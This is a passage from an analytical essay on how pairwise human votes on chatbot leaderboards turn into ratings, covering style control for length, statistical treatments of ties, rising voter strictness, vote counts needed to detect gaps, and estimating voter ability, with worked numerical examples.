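Length raises the same problem as loading time. A longer answer may contain padding or a step that the shorter one left out. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression cannot distinguish these cases. If the whole length coefficient reflected useful content, style control would wrongly remove 43 points from the lead of a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its opponent's.

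Ratings can be hard to interpret even after controlling for style, as one model in *RSI Arena* shows. In the second round, the AI agents received the votes on their models and three more days to train them. The median answer of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to a reference model. Much of the gain may be real, because 61-token answers probably left out things that users wanted. Alternatively, the style control, which used a single coefficient for length, may have removed too little of the advantage of writing eight times as much. Across the ten models in the study, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark results.

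A single length coefficient is only an average across prompts. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time on typical prompts and 66% of the time on prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of the study's scales. Style control with one coefficient would correct too little on the higher-scoring prompts and too much on others.

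The same study found that models with higher benchmark scores were more popular, but that this link weakened by about half when the regression included characteristics of the answers. Some of the popularity of more capable models therefore seems to come from features that a regression can control for. Those features included judged accuracy as well as style, so controlling for style alone might weaken the link much less.

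The largest test of whether adjusted ratings measure capability better than raw ones is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of capability.

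Their choice of features may be part of the reason. Variety of vocabulary had one of the most stable effects, raising the odds of winning by 17% per standard deviation, or 27 Elo points. A varied vocabulary may be only a matter of style, but it may also come from saying more, in which case controlling for it removes some of the effect of content.

By contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that winning answers were longer than losing ones even when they were no better on the criteria most important for safety.

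Anyone comparing ratings with task success also has a good reply to the objection. An extra example or a friendly explanation may be useful, but it does not affect whether a program passes its tests, so style control should remove the votes an answer gains from it. Style control harms this comparison only where the longer answer is also more likely to be correct.

On tasks with known answers, we can test for that harm by adding correctness to a regression that already includes length. If the length coefficient stays the same, voters preferred longer answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. If it falls towards zero, they were rewarding correct answers that happened to be long. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar approach for content, with a regression that includes both length and an estimate of how much of each answer's meaning is missing from the other.

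Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Together, the two also give a rough range for the gap between any two models. If half of the estimated style effect is bias and half is quality that matters to the reader, the appropriate gap is about halfway between the raw and adjusted gaps.

### An experiment that would separate them

Regression on existing votes can't rule out an unmeasured difference between long and short answers. Researchers can rule it out with an experiment in which they change the style and keep the content fixed. They could take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, write each in a plain and a heavily formatted version, check that the rewriting did not alter any claim, and show voters randomly chosen pairs.

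Suppose voters prefer the correct answer 70% of the time when both answers have the same style, a gap of 147 points. When both answers have the same content, voters prefer the formatted one 57% of the time, a gap of 49 points. If the two effects add up, an unformatted correct answer should lead a formatted incorrect one by 98 points and win 64% of votes. If it won only 55%, formatting would also be making errors harder to notice, which a style term alone can't correct for.

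Testing the effect of length requires one more version of the answer, because an answer can be longer through padding or through useful detail. Voters would compare the short answer with a padded one and with one that adds relevant facts. The padded answer's advantage over the short one measures bias, and any further advantage of the detailed answer measures the value of its content.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

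Giving voters different instructions may reduce the bias directly. *SocialArena* (2026), which evaluates role-playing, gave its annotators detailed criteria and required a reason for every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. This is a weak test, though, because the median difference in length was three tokens, too little for most annotators to notice.

### A taste that obeys the product rule

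A test for intransitivity cannot replace these measurements. As Xing noted, if judges give each model a fixed bonus for its style, their preferences obey the product rule, so the test would not detect the bonus.

For example, models A, B and C might have abilities of 200, 100 and 0 Elo points, and formatting bonuses of 0, 150 and 50. With full discrimination, their ratings are 200, 250 and 50. B beats A in 57% of votes, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 76%. The leads around the loop are 50, 150 and −200 points, which add up to zero, so the votes pass the cycle test. But the ratings still put B ahead of A, although A is 100 points more able.

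A preference for length that follows Arena's formula would almost satisfy the product rule. If three models always write 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the relative difference in length is one third between each model and the next. Between the shortest and the longest it is three fifths, slightly less than the two thirds that the rule requires. With the 2024 coefficient and a standard deviation of 0.30, the leads around the loop would add up to about 10 points instead of zero. Detecting a total that small would take roughly 15,000 votes on each pair.

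### Compression and stretching

Style widens a rating gap when the better model has the more popular style, and narrows or even reverses it when the weaker model does. Suppose A leads B by 100 points when their answers are equally long. With Arena's 2024 coefficient for length, A's raw lead is about 143 points if its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's, and 57 points if they are one standard deviation shorter. If A's lead at equal length were only 30 points, answers one standard deviation shorter would put it 13 points behind B.

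In practice, style has both narrowed and widened the gaps between models' ratings. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until style control separated them. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own chat model led the best agent-trained model by 21 points in the raw ratings but by only 1 point after style control.

Style also pushed the top ratings in that study further above the average. The ratings always average 1,000, and controlling for style lowered NVIDIA's model from 1,182 to 1,095. About half of its lead over the average model therefore came from measured style, or from content that goes with it. This pattern is likely wherever weak models write very short answers, but style can't widen the gaps as much among models that all write long, well-formatted answers.

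As explained earlier, variation in style from prompt to prompt also compresses gaps, but at Arena's length coefficient it takes only a point or two off a lead of 100. Large compression on Arena would therefore need another cause, unless the weaker models consistently wrote in the style that voters preferred.

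## Deciding how to count ties

The way an analyst counts ties can compress ratings far more than style does. Of the 1.8 million Arena votes that Chen and colleagues counted between May 2023 and August 2024, 18.7% were plain ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". More than a third of the votes therefore had no winner, and the size of a rating gap depends heavily on how the analyst counts them.

### Four treatments of the same votes

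Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. They prefer A 300 times and B 200 times, call a tie 350 times, and choose "both are bad" 150 times. Most analyses pool the last two groups, which gives 500 ties.

The simplest method is to drop the ties. A's odds are then 300/200, or 1.5, which is 0.405 in log-odds and a gap of 70 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for both models adds 250 to each side, which lowers the odds to 550/450, or 1.22, and reduces the gap to 35 points.

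The other two treatments add a parameter for ties. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that voters call a tie when the difference they notice is smaller than some threshold. If a and b are the strengths of the two models and θ is at least 1, then

probability that A wins = a / (a + θb)

probability that B wins = b / (b + θa)

and the remaining votes are ties. In log-odds, this becomes

log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score − ln θ

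where the alternative to winning is either losing or tying. A won 300 votes and failed to win 700, so its log-odds are −0.847. B won 200 and failed to win 800, so its log-odds are −1.386. Subtracting B's equation from A's cancels the threshold and leaves twice the score gap. The gap is therefore 0.27, or 47 points, and θ is 3.06.

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

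probability that A wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

probability of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

B's probability of winning has b as its numerator. Dividing A's probability by B's gives a/b, whatever the value of ν, so the gap is again 70 points. The tie parameter ν is 500/√(300 × 200), or 2.04. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson started from the requirement that the odds of a win over a loss equal the ratio of the strengths. The Rao–Kupper model does not meet this requirement.

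Each treatment implies something different about how voters would have split the 500 ties if they had been forced to choose.

| Treatment | Gap | Implied split of the ties | A's share if voters had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 70 points | 300 to 200 | 60% |
| Half a win each | 35 points | 250 to 250 | 55% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47 points | 267 to 233 | 57% |
| Davidson, with its own ν for this pair | 70 points | 300 to 200 | 60% |

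A site could find out which is closest by asking voters who call a tie which answer they would pick if they had to.

Counting ties as half wins also halves the standard error, from 16 points to 8. The gap shrinks by the same factor, so A's lead is about four and a half standard errors from zero under either treatment, and the evidence that A is better is equally strong.

When two models are close, the half-win gap is roughly the decisive-vote gap multiplied by the share of votes that are decisive. That share is one half in the example and 64% in the data of Chen and colleagues, where half wins would make a typical small gap about a third smaller. If every pair had the same share of ties, counting ties as half wins would be close to rescaling every gap by the same factor. But the share varies between pairs, so no single factor reverses the change exactly.

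### Which treatment keeps the link to task success

As derived earlier, a perfect checker's decisive votes give the gap in task-success log-odds. Dropping ties preserves this gap, as does Davidson's model if every pair has its own tie parameter. Counting each tie as half a win distorts it, and so does the Rao–Kupper model. For the earlier models with success rates of 99% and 90%, the true gap is 417 points, but the Rao–Kupper model gives 217. When decisive votes are rare, that model gives about half of the decisive-vote gap.

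Davidson's model loses the link if all pairs share one tie parameter. A perfect checker's votes on models with success rates p and q imply

ν = [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For two models that each solve half of the tasks, ν is 2. For two models with success rates of 99% and 90%, it is 29.9, because nearly every comparison is a tie. An analyst who applied ν = 2 from other pairs to the second pair would estimate a gap of only 63 points, because the large number of ties would count as evidence that the two models are nearly equal.

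The odds can be correct even if voters don't check answers perfectly. Suppose voters sometimes overlook a difference in correctness and call a tie. If they overlook the same share of A's mistakes as of B's, both models lose the same proportion of their wins, and the odds stay correct. If A's mistakes are harder to notice, perhaps because A writes more fluently, the odds shift in A's favor. For example, if A alone is correct on 30% of tasks and B alone on 20%, but voters miss half of A's mistakes and none of B's, A's lead grows from 70 points to 191.

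As noted earlier, dropping ties does not remove guesses, because a voter who guesses still casts a decisive vote.

### What voters mean by a tie

Voters may call a tie because the models are about equally good, because the prompt was so easy that both answers were right, because both answers failed, or because the voters could not tell which answer was better. Counting a tie as half a win for each model moves their ratings closer together, which only the first reason justifies.

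In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether draws carry useful information about the models. They used three sets of votes collected on Arena: 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 systems that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws. For each of four rating systems (Elo, an online version of Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill), they went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

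Skipping rating updates after draws improved the predictions, even though the battles being predicted still included draws. Averaged over the datasets, the relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. On the web-search battles, for example, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

Two checks support the result. Skipping the same number of updates at random changed almost nothing, so the gain did not come from making fewer updates. Ignoring draws also spreads the ratings further apart, which affects how often a system predicts a draw, but the gain remained when Tang and colleagues varied how close two ratings had to be for them to predict a draw.

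They also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no clear difference, though draws were less common on the most subjective prompts. This fits the idea that many draws occur because both models answer an easy factual question correctly.

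Their evidence that draws have little to do with how close the models are is weaker. The draw rate was nearly the same at all rating gaps except the largest tenth, where it was 4% to 11% lower. But Davidson's model, in which closeness does matter, predicts almost the same pattern. If equally rated language models tie in a third of their battles, it predicts that those 200 points apart will tie in 30%, only a tenth less often. Most pairs on Arena are too close for a large effect to appear.

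Tang and colleagues also pooled plain ties with "both are bad", which probably hides part of the effect of difficulty. Easy prompts should produce more plain ties and fewer cases in which both models fail. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy, single-turn English prompts and 17.2% on English prompts overall. The increase in plain ties on easy prompts is therefore probably larger than 37%. Researchers can check this with the 2025 votes described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which record the two outcomes separately.

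### What modelling ties gains

A model that includes ties uses more of the data than one that drops them, and it can predict how often a pair will tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* compared 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models on votes covering 3,455 pairs of 129 language models. Its main extension gives each pair its own tie parameter, calculated from a few numbers for each language model. This flexibility helps because, as with the perfect checker, two strong models should tie much more often than two average ones.

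The extended models matched the observed win and tie rates more closely than the standard ones did. But Bakshi and colleagues describe the results on held-out votes as mixed, with the extended models doing better on some measures of accuracy and worse on others.

Tie models like these may improve mostly by predicting ties better, as Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models did. That helps little in measuring the gap between two language models on decisive votes. Tie models are more useful for predicting all outcomes or studying what makes voters call a tie. However, a tie parameter that is too rigid distorts the gaps between language models, which dropping ties would have avoided.

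### What "both are bad" means

Voters who choose a plain tie compare the two answers with each other, while those who choose "both are bad" compare them with their own standard. Chen and colleagues describe the second choice with a rule in which the voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below a minimum quality, and otherwise picks the better one. Two rejected answers may therefore differ a lot in quality or not at all. As expected under this rule, voters chose "both are bad" in 20.4% of battles between the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% of those between the strongest third.

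The Rao–Kupper threshold applies to the difference between two answers, so it does not describe "both are bad" votes well. If we remove the 150 such votes from the worked example and keep the 350 plain ties, the half-win gap rises from 35 points to 41 and the Rao–Kupper gap from 47 to 50, while the decisive-vote gap stays at 70. Real estimates change too. Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier for versions of the same model rises from 1.21 to 1.43 when Davidson's model includes only plain ties instead of both kinds.

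Some databases treat "both are bad" as a loss. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* records a win as 1, a plain tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both are bad" as 0. These scores make sense as a record of failure, but converting them into ratings is unsafe. In the worked example, A would average 0.475 and B 0.375. Treating A's average as an ordinary win rate would place A 17 rating points behind B, even though A won more votes.

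### Voters became harder to satisfy

A standard can change even when the models do not. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 1.26 million votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Every model was either a dated version that its developer promised not to change or a published set of weights. Their regression gave each pair its own baseline, so the estimated trend comes only from changes in the verdicts on the same two models.

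The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of plain ties stayed about the same. In all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, the share of rejections rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who votes cannot explain the whole rise. Arena identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address, which usually makes it possible to follow someone over time. Among 24,508 addresses seen over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among votes from the same address on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Newcomers also became stricter, with the chance that their first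 recorded vote was "both are bad" rising by 1.25 points a month.

Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, since prompts might have become harder, only reduced the trend to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts it was still 1.30. Arena also changed its voting page 56 times during the period, and within the intervals between those changes the trend was 1.03 points a month. The data contain no prompt text, so the controls may have missed some change in the questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under their standard assumptions, such hidden differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the trend.

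The "both are bad" votes suggest that people came to expect more as AI improved. The average rating of the models in use rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, yet the overall share of these votes hardly moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Stricter voting roughly offset the improvement in the models. Voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous battle, so expectations seem to have risen gradually. The data do not show whether voters demanded higher quality or simply noticed more flaws. The effect of better models also can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

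The stronger model's share of decisive votes, by contrast, was flat in 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes in the study. The 95% interval for its total change over 7.4 months runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. In 2023, the share fell during the first months, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May level. A fall from 72% to 67% would shrink a gap by 41 Elo points. Few people voted in those early months, and on a small set of models, so this is weak evidence that voters became less discriminating, but it is a reason to be careful with gaps from the site's first months.

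### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

The rise was about the same across models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some pairs and remove it from others. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they set aside every pair that included that model. They estimated how much stricter voters were each month from the remaining pairs of unchanged models, then subtracted these monthly effects from the verdicts on the model.

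Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and a developer looking at one of them might have concluded that the model had got worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still had a significant upward trend. A site can therefore track how often users reject a model's answers if it keeps some old models in the draw as a reference.

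### Ratings that pool months

When ratings count "both are bad" as half a win, this drift changes the gaps between models. In the 2024 averages, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes throughout, but the decisive share of all votes on a given pair fell from about 71% in January to 56% in August.

| Treatment | Gap in January 2024 | Gap in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 119 points | 119 points |
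| Half a win each | 83 points | 65 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 91 points | 82 points |
| Davidson, with a new ν each month | 119 points | 119 points |

When ties count as half wins, the gap shrinks by about a fifth in seven months, although neither the models nor the voters' preferences between them have changed. A leaderboard that pools the whole period would show a gap somewhere in between, depending on when each pair received most of its votes. Two pairs with the same true gap could then have different published gaps because one was compared mainly in January and the other in August. Comparing months of 2024, which looked safe earlier, is safe only for ratings based on decisive votes.

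The effect is largest for old models that stay on the site for a long time. New models receive fewer rejections because they are better, so the gaps between current models don't necessarily shrink from year to year.

The flat trend in decisive votes also counts slightly against the Rao–Kupper model. If voters had simply raised their threshold for seeing a difference, only the clearer differences would have produced decisive votes, and the stronger model's share of them should have risen from 66.5% to about 68.3%. That rise of 1.8 points is just inside the interval Chen and colleagues report, so their data do not rule it out.

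Chen and colleagues' own ratings count both kinds of tie as half a win, and they correlate at 0.999 with ratings based only on decisive votes. This is good evidence that how ties are counted barely affects the ranking. But the correlation would be the same if counting ties shrank every gap between ratings by the same factor, so it doesn't show that the gaps stay the same size. Anyone comparing rating gaps with task success should refit the ratings without ties, or at least find out how the published ratings count them.

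Arena itself seems to count a tie as half a win for each model. Bakshi and colleagues labelled this Arena's rule in November 2026, and the announcement of LMArena's ranking package describes the Bradley–Terry model and its extension for style without mentioning a model of ties.

The votes that Chen and colleagues studied end on 14 August 2024, so they do not show whether standards have kept rising. The mix of votes has changed since then, because in May 2026 Arena began counting converted one-model chats, which contain no ties. Suppose A and B from the worked example receive another 1,000 of these votes, and A again wins 60% of them. If ties count as half a win, A's lead grows from 35 points to 53, even though its share of decisive votes is unchanged.

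## Telling equal models from differences voters miss

Dropping ties leaves only the votes that picked a winner, and for many pairs of models these split almost evenly. A win rate near 50% can mean that the models are equally good, that too few people have voted, or that voters can't see a real difference. Only missed differences consistently shrink the gaps between ratings, because a shortage of votes can make a gap look either too large or too small.

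### Equal models

Votes can put an upper bound on the gap in voters' preferences between two models, but they can't prove that the models are equal. If 200 decisive votes split evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 43% to 57%, so either model could still lead by up to 48 Elo points. If 3,200 votes split evenly, the limit falls to 12 points. Treating two models as interchangeable therefore requires first deciding how large a gap would matter, then checking that the interval excludes it.

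An even split is also an average over the prompts that people happened to type. On easy prompts both models may be right, which leaves voters no difference to find, even if the models are far apart on harder tasks. Votes can also split evenly when one model gives better answers and the other has a more popular style. An even split is therefore good evidence of equal ability only if the prompts are hard enough and style has little effect on votes.

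### Too few votes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many decisive votes it takes to detect a difference. Let δ be the distance between the true win rate and one half. After n votes, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 1/(2√n). To have a 90% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, δ must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives

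n = 2.63/δ²

| True gap | Win rate | δ | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 0.140 | 130 |
| 70 points | 60.0% | 0.100 | 260 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 0.071 | 520 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 0.029 | 3,200 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 0.014 | 12,700 |

If a third or more of votes have no winner, as in Arena's data up to August 2024, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 5,000 votes in total.

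These figures are for direct battles between the two models. Arena can also estimate the gap from battles with other opponents, but each model then needs about 6,300 decisive votes, even if the opponents' ratings are known exactly. That calculation assumes the product rule holds, but the typical misfit on Arena is around 15 points per pair, so a 20-point gap inferred from other battles remains doubtful however many votes there are.

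Lee counted how often pairs of models were within 0.10 of an even split, a rating gap of at most about 70 points. The last column applies the rule to the median δ of those close pairs.

| Votes | Pairs compared | Share within 0.10 of even | Median δ of the close pairs | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 34 | 17.6% | 0.072 | 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20.0% | 0.037 | 1,900 |
| Images | 5,016 | 14.2% | 0.045 | 1,300 |
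| Code | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | 1,100 |

The Arena row covers only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, and its 17.6% represents six pairs. Lee used votes from a 2023 dataset, when strong models were often compared with much weaker ones. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time. Close pairs are far more common among leading models now. The top fifty models on Arena in May 2026 were within 50 points of one another, so their ratings imply a win probability within 0.10 of 0.5 for every pair among them.

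The image and code figures are less reliable, because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. If one model's true win rate is 75%, its observed win rate over ten votes will still fall between 40% and 60% about 22% of the time. In the code comparisons, voters could run the programs before choosing. Lee infers from the 41% figure that preferences stay hard to resolve even with that check, and suggests that readability and interface design also matter. But small samples and closely matched models could produce the same figure.

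MT-Bench is a fixed set of questions with written criteria for judging the answers. Lee argues that differences are easier to detect on MT-Bench than on Arena because results vary less from prompt to prompt. With 50 votes per pair, the median distance from an even split was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But among the pairs in the table, the median win rate was closer to even on MT-Bench than on Arena, so the result seems to depend on which Arena pairs Lee included.

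The proposed explanation also has a problem. For models in both datasets, Lee finds that the variance between prompts is 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.5. But almost every Arena prompt has only one vote per pair, so the Arena figure includes disagreement between voters. Lee lists that disagreement separately for MT-Bench, as 0.015. Adding it to the MT-Bench figure lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

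Changing how votes are distributed among types of prompt doesn't help much either. Lee proves that when all types are about equally informative, no distribution does substantially better than one in proportion to how common each type is. Concentrating votes on the most informative types works only if a few types account for most of the difference. When Lee tried this on existing MT-Bench votes, the average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, but it didn't rise on Arena votes.

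Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate δ. For example, if one model wins 56% of 50 votes, the rule requires 731 votes. But the estimate from a pilot that small is rough. Its standard error is seven percentage points, so the true win rate could be 70%, and 66 votes would be enough, or it could be 50%, and no number would be enough. Lee's more important advice is to describe a comparison with too few votes as underpowered, not as evidence that the models are equal.

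### Differences that voters miss

More votes eventually settle which model voters prefer, but not whether voters noticed everything that matters. Xing starts from a theory in economics called rational inattention, in which people decide how carefully to look by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out. For a voter who behaves this way,

log-odds of choosing A = default + (value of A − value of B) / cost of information

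The default is the voter's leaning before examining the answers. The attention multiplier is one divided by the cost of information, and it serves as discrimination in the working equation. If the cost of information doubles, the same difference in value has half the effect on the vote. Xing uses the theory as a reason to adopt this equation for votes in general, but does not claim to have shown that voters solve such a problem.

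Votes can split evenly because two answers are about equally good or because voters miss the difference between them. Suppose two summaries of a contract omit the same minor clause and differ only in wording. Most voters will rightly be nearly indifferent. If one summary instead confidently states the wrong termination date, voters who don't check the contract may split just as evenly.

The next table gives the multipliers and gaps for the earlier example in which uneven attention reverses a fitted ranking. There are no defaults, and each pair has the same number of votes.

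| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Win rate | Gap in direct votes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 69 points | −21 points |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 69 points | 171 points |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 347 points | 192 points |

Voters have trouble seeing B's flaws next to A's answers but easily see C's flaws next to B's answers, so B gets many easy wins that A does not. The regression therefore puts B 21 points ahead of A, even though the majority picks the better model in every pair. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

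Hidden differences also make votes less informative. Xing proves that if the true difference in log-odds is d and the multiplier is β, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²d²). By Lee's rule, a 100-point gap takes about 130 decisive votes to detect if voters see all of it. If they see half, it looks like a 50-point gap and takes 520. If they see a tenth, it takes 12,700, and if they see none, no number of votes is enough.

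By the same arithmetic, doubling voters' attention helps as much as quadrupling the number of voters. A site that sends extra votes to its closest pairs, on the grounds that even contests are the most informative, may be using them on comparisons that voters aren't able to make.

### Why votes alone cannot separate the explanations

Suppose A wins 55% of a very large number of decisive votes, which puts its log-odds at 0.2. At least three explanations fit exactly.

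| Explanation | True difference | Attention multiplier | Default or style term | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and voters see it all | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, and voters see a tenth of it | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B is better, but A has the more popular style | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Xing's proof extends this to any number of pairs, because each pair's default can account for whatever the assumed differences and multipliers leave unexplained. More votes make it possible to estimate the 0.2 more precisely, but not to separate it into its parts. A Bayesian analysis has to assume something about attention, and the votes can't correct a wrong assumption.

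If defaults are ruled out, the majority is right about every pair in which attention is above zero, so direct votes reveal which model is better. They don't reveal how much better it is, because any larger true difference with a proportionally smaller multiplier fits the votes equally well. This is the more serious limit for someone comparing ratings with task success, since that comparison needs the size of the gap.

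The cyclic share that Xing found in Arena votes doesn't establish whether models are equal or voters miss their differences, because cycles can have causes other than inattention and uniformly low attention doesn't produce them.

### Extra information that could help

The most direct way to separate the two cases is to have voters compare answers whose difference in quality is already known. Researchers can then plot voters' log-odds of choosing the better answer against that difference and read the attention multiplier from the slope. For chatbots, they can use questions with known answers.

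Xing applies the method to data from a visual task. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference in quality, in steps from 0 to 3. Each step added an average of 1.14 to the log-odds of a correct choice, ranging from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. At a difference of one step, the least discriminating participant would therefore choose correctly 61% of the time and the most discriminating 94%.

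In the same data, people took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single response time contained 0.035 bits. Identifying which of the four sizes applied could take up to 2 bits, so one response time still provides little information, but average response times over many choices could be useful.

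Response times may work less well on chatbot answers. Long answers take longer to read, whatever their quality. More importantly, the time people take probably depends on the difference they perceive. A voter who misses a wrong date may take as long to choose as one comparing two equally good summaries. The visual experiment doesn't test what happens when people miss a difference, because both bars were in plain view.

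Xing also had records of where people looked. For a given difference between the bars, an extra second spent looking at one of them was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already inclined to choose.

If model A wins half its votes against model B, repeated judgments of the same two answers can show whether voters split evenly on each prompt or agree that A is better on some prompts and B on others. In the second case, voters can see differences between the answers. But repeats under the same conditions only give a more precise estimate of the product of attention and true difference, and can't separate the two.

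Repeating a vote can help separate equal models from differences voters miss only if the conditions change. Suppose A wins 52% of votes when people decide quickly, and 70% when other people judge the same answers with more time and access to reference works. The log-odds rise from 0.08 to 0.85. If the extra help did not change what voters value, the quick voters detected less than a tenth of what the careful ones did. If A had won 50% under both conditions, the models would be more likely to be equal, though both groups could still have missed the same flaw. Xing suggests experiments that vary time, access to information and AI assistance.

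Facts about the models can also substitute for some of the missing information, as family relations did for Bakshi and colleagues. Their multipliers measure how decisive voters are about one kind of pair relative to another, but can't show whether voters miss half of the difference in every pair.

### Estimating each voter's ability

Some voters are more perceptive than others, so it seems natural to estimate each voter's ability and give more weight to the best ones. am-ELO, the method of Liu and colleagues, borrows its approach from the scoring of exams. It gives each voter an ability θ that multiplies the difference between two models' scores:

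probability that the voter prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (A's score − B's score)))

The method estimates the models' scores and the voters' abilities together, starting with provisional values and improving them in small steps. A voter's ability, θ, rises when they pick higher-scoring models more often than the current values predict, and falls when they do so less often. A voter who tends to pick the lower-scoring model ends up with a negative θ.

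Reversing every score and every ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues rule out the reversed solution by requiring the abilities to add up to one, which amounts to assuming that most people vote sensibly. When they dropped this requirement and started five runs from random values, two produced one ranking and three produced its exact reverse.

The test of am-ELO used Arena votes from April to June 2023. The dataset contains 33,000 conversations from 13,000 network addresses, but only 42 voters had cast the required minimum of 50 votes. Together they cast 4,321 votes on 20 models. am-ELO predicted votes slightly better than the traditional Elo method. The mean squared error fell from 0.1238 to 0.1208, and the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.749 to 0.758. A single regression without voter abilities reached an AUC of 0.750.

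The method did much better against deliberately bad votes. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half of the annotators, for example by reversing every choice. The am-ELO ranking then disagreed with the original ranking only 30% as much as the other methods' rankings did, except when the annotators' votes were all changed to ties, which hardly affects a ranking. am-ELO also scored about 90% at identifying the annotators whose votes had been altered, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

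Few Arena voters cast enough votes for a site to estimate their individual abilities. In Chen and colleagues' data, about 492,000 identifiers cast 1.8 million votes, fewer than four each on average. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. A site could therefore estimate abilities for its most active voters, but they may not resemble the rest.

A more basic limitation is that θ measures agreement with a ranking that the same voters produced. Suppose 80% of voters like B's fluent style and prefer B to A by 3 to 1, while the other 20% notice B's errors and prefer A by 3 to 1. B wins 65% of all votes, a lead of 108 points. am-ELO would give the careful minority a negative ability. If the site then removed them, as Liu and colleagues propose for voters with negative ability, B's lead would grow to 191 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure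 mainly reflects discrimination and consistency with other annotators.

The same weakness affects methods for language-model judges. Xu and colleagues assume that judges make independent errors given the model scores and each judge's discrimination, and leave shared biases to future work. They also give each judge one discrimination value for all tasks, so a judge that is excellent on code and poor on history gets a value in between.

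*Who can we trust?* (2026) compares a similar method, which estimates each judge's discrimination from the judges' own verdicts, with one that uses human judgments. The second method adjusts each judge's stated probabilities to match the human judgments as closely as possible, separately for each aspect of quality. Human judgments can expose a mistake that all the machine judges share, unless people make it too. The study scores both methods by how well they reproduce the order of human scores, which would not reveal whether the gaps are the right size.

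### Can people rank models stronger than themselves?

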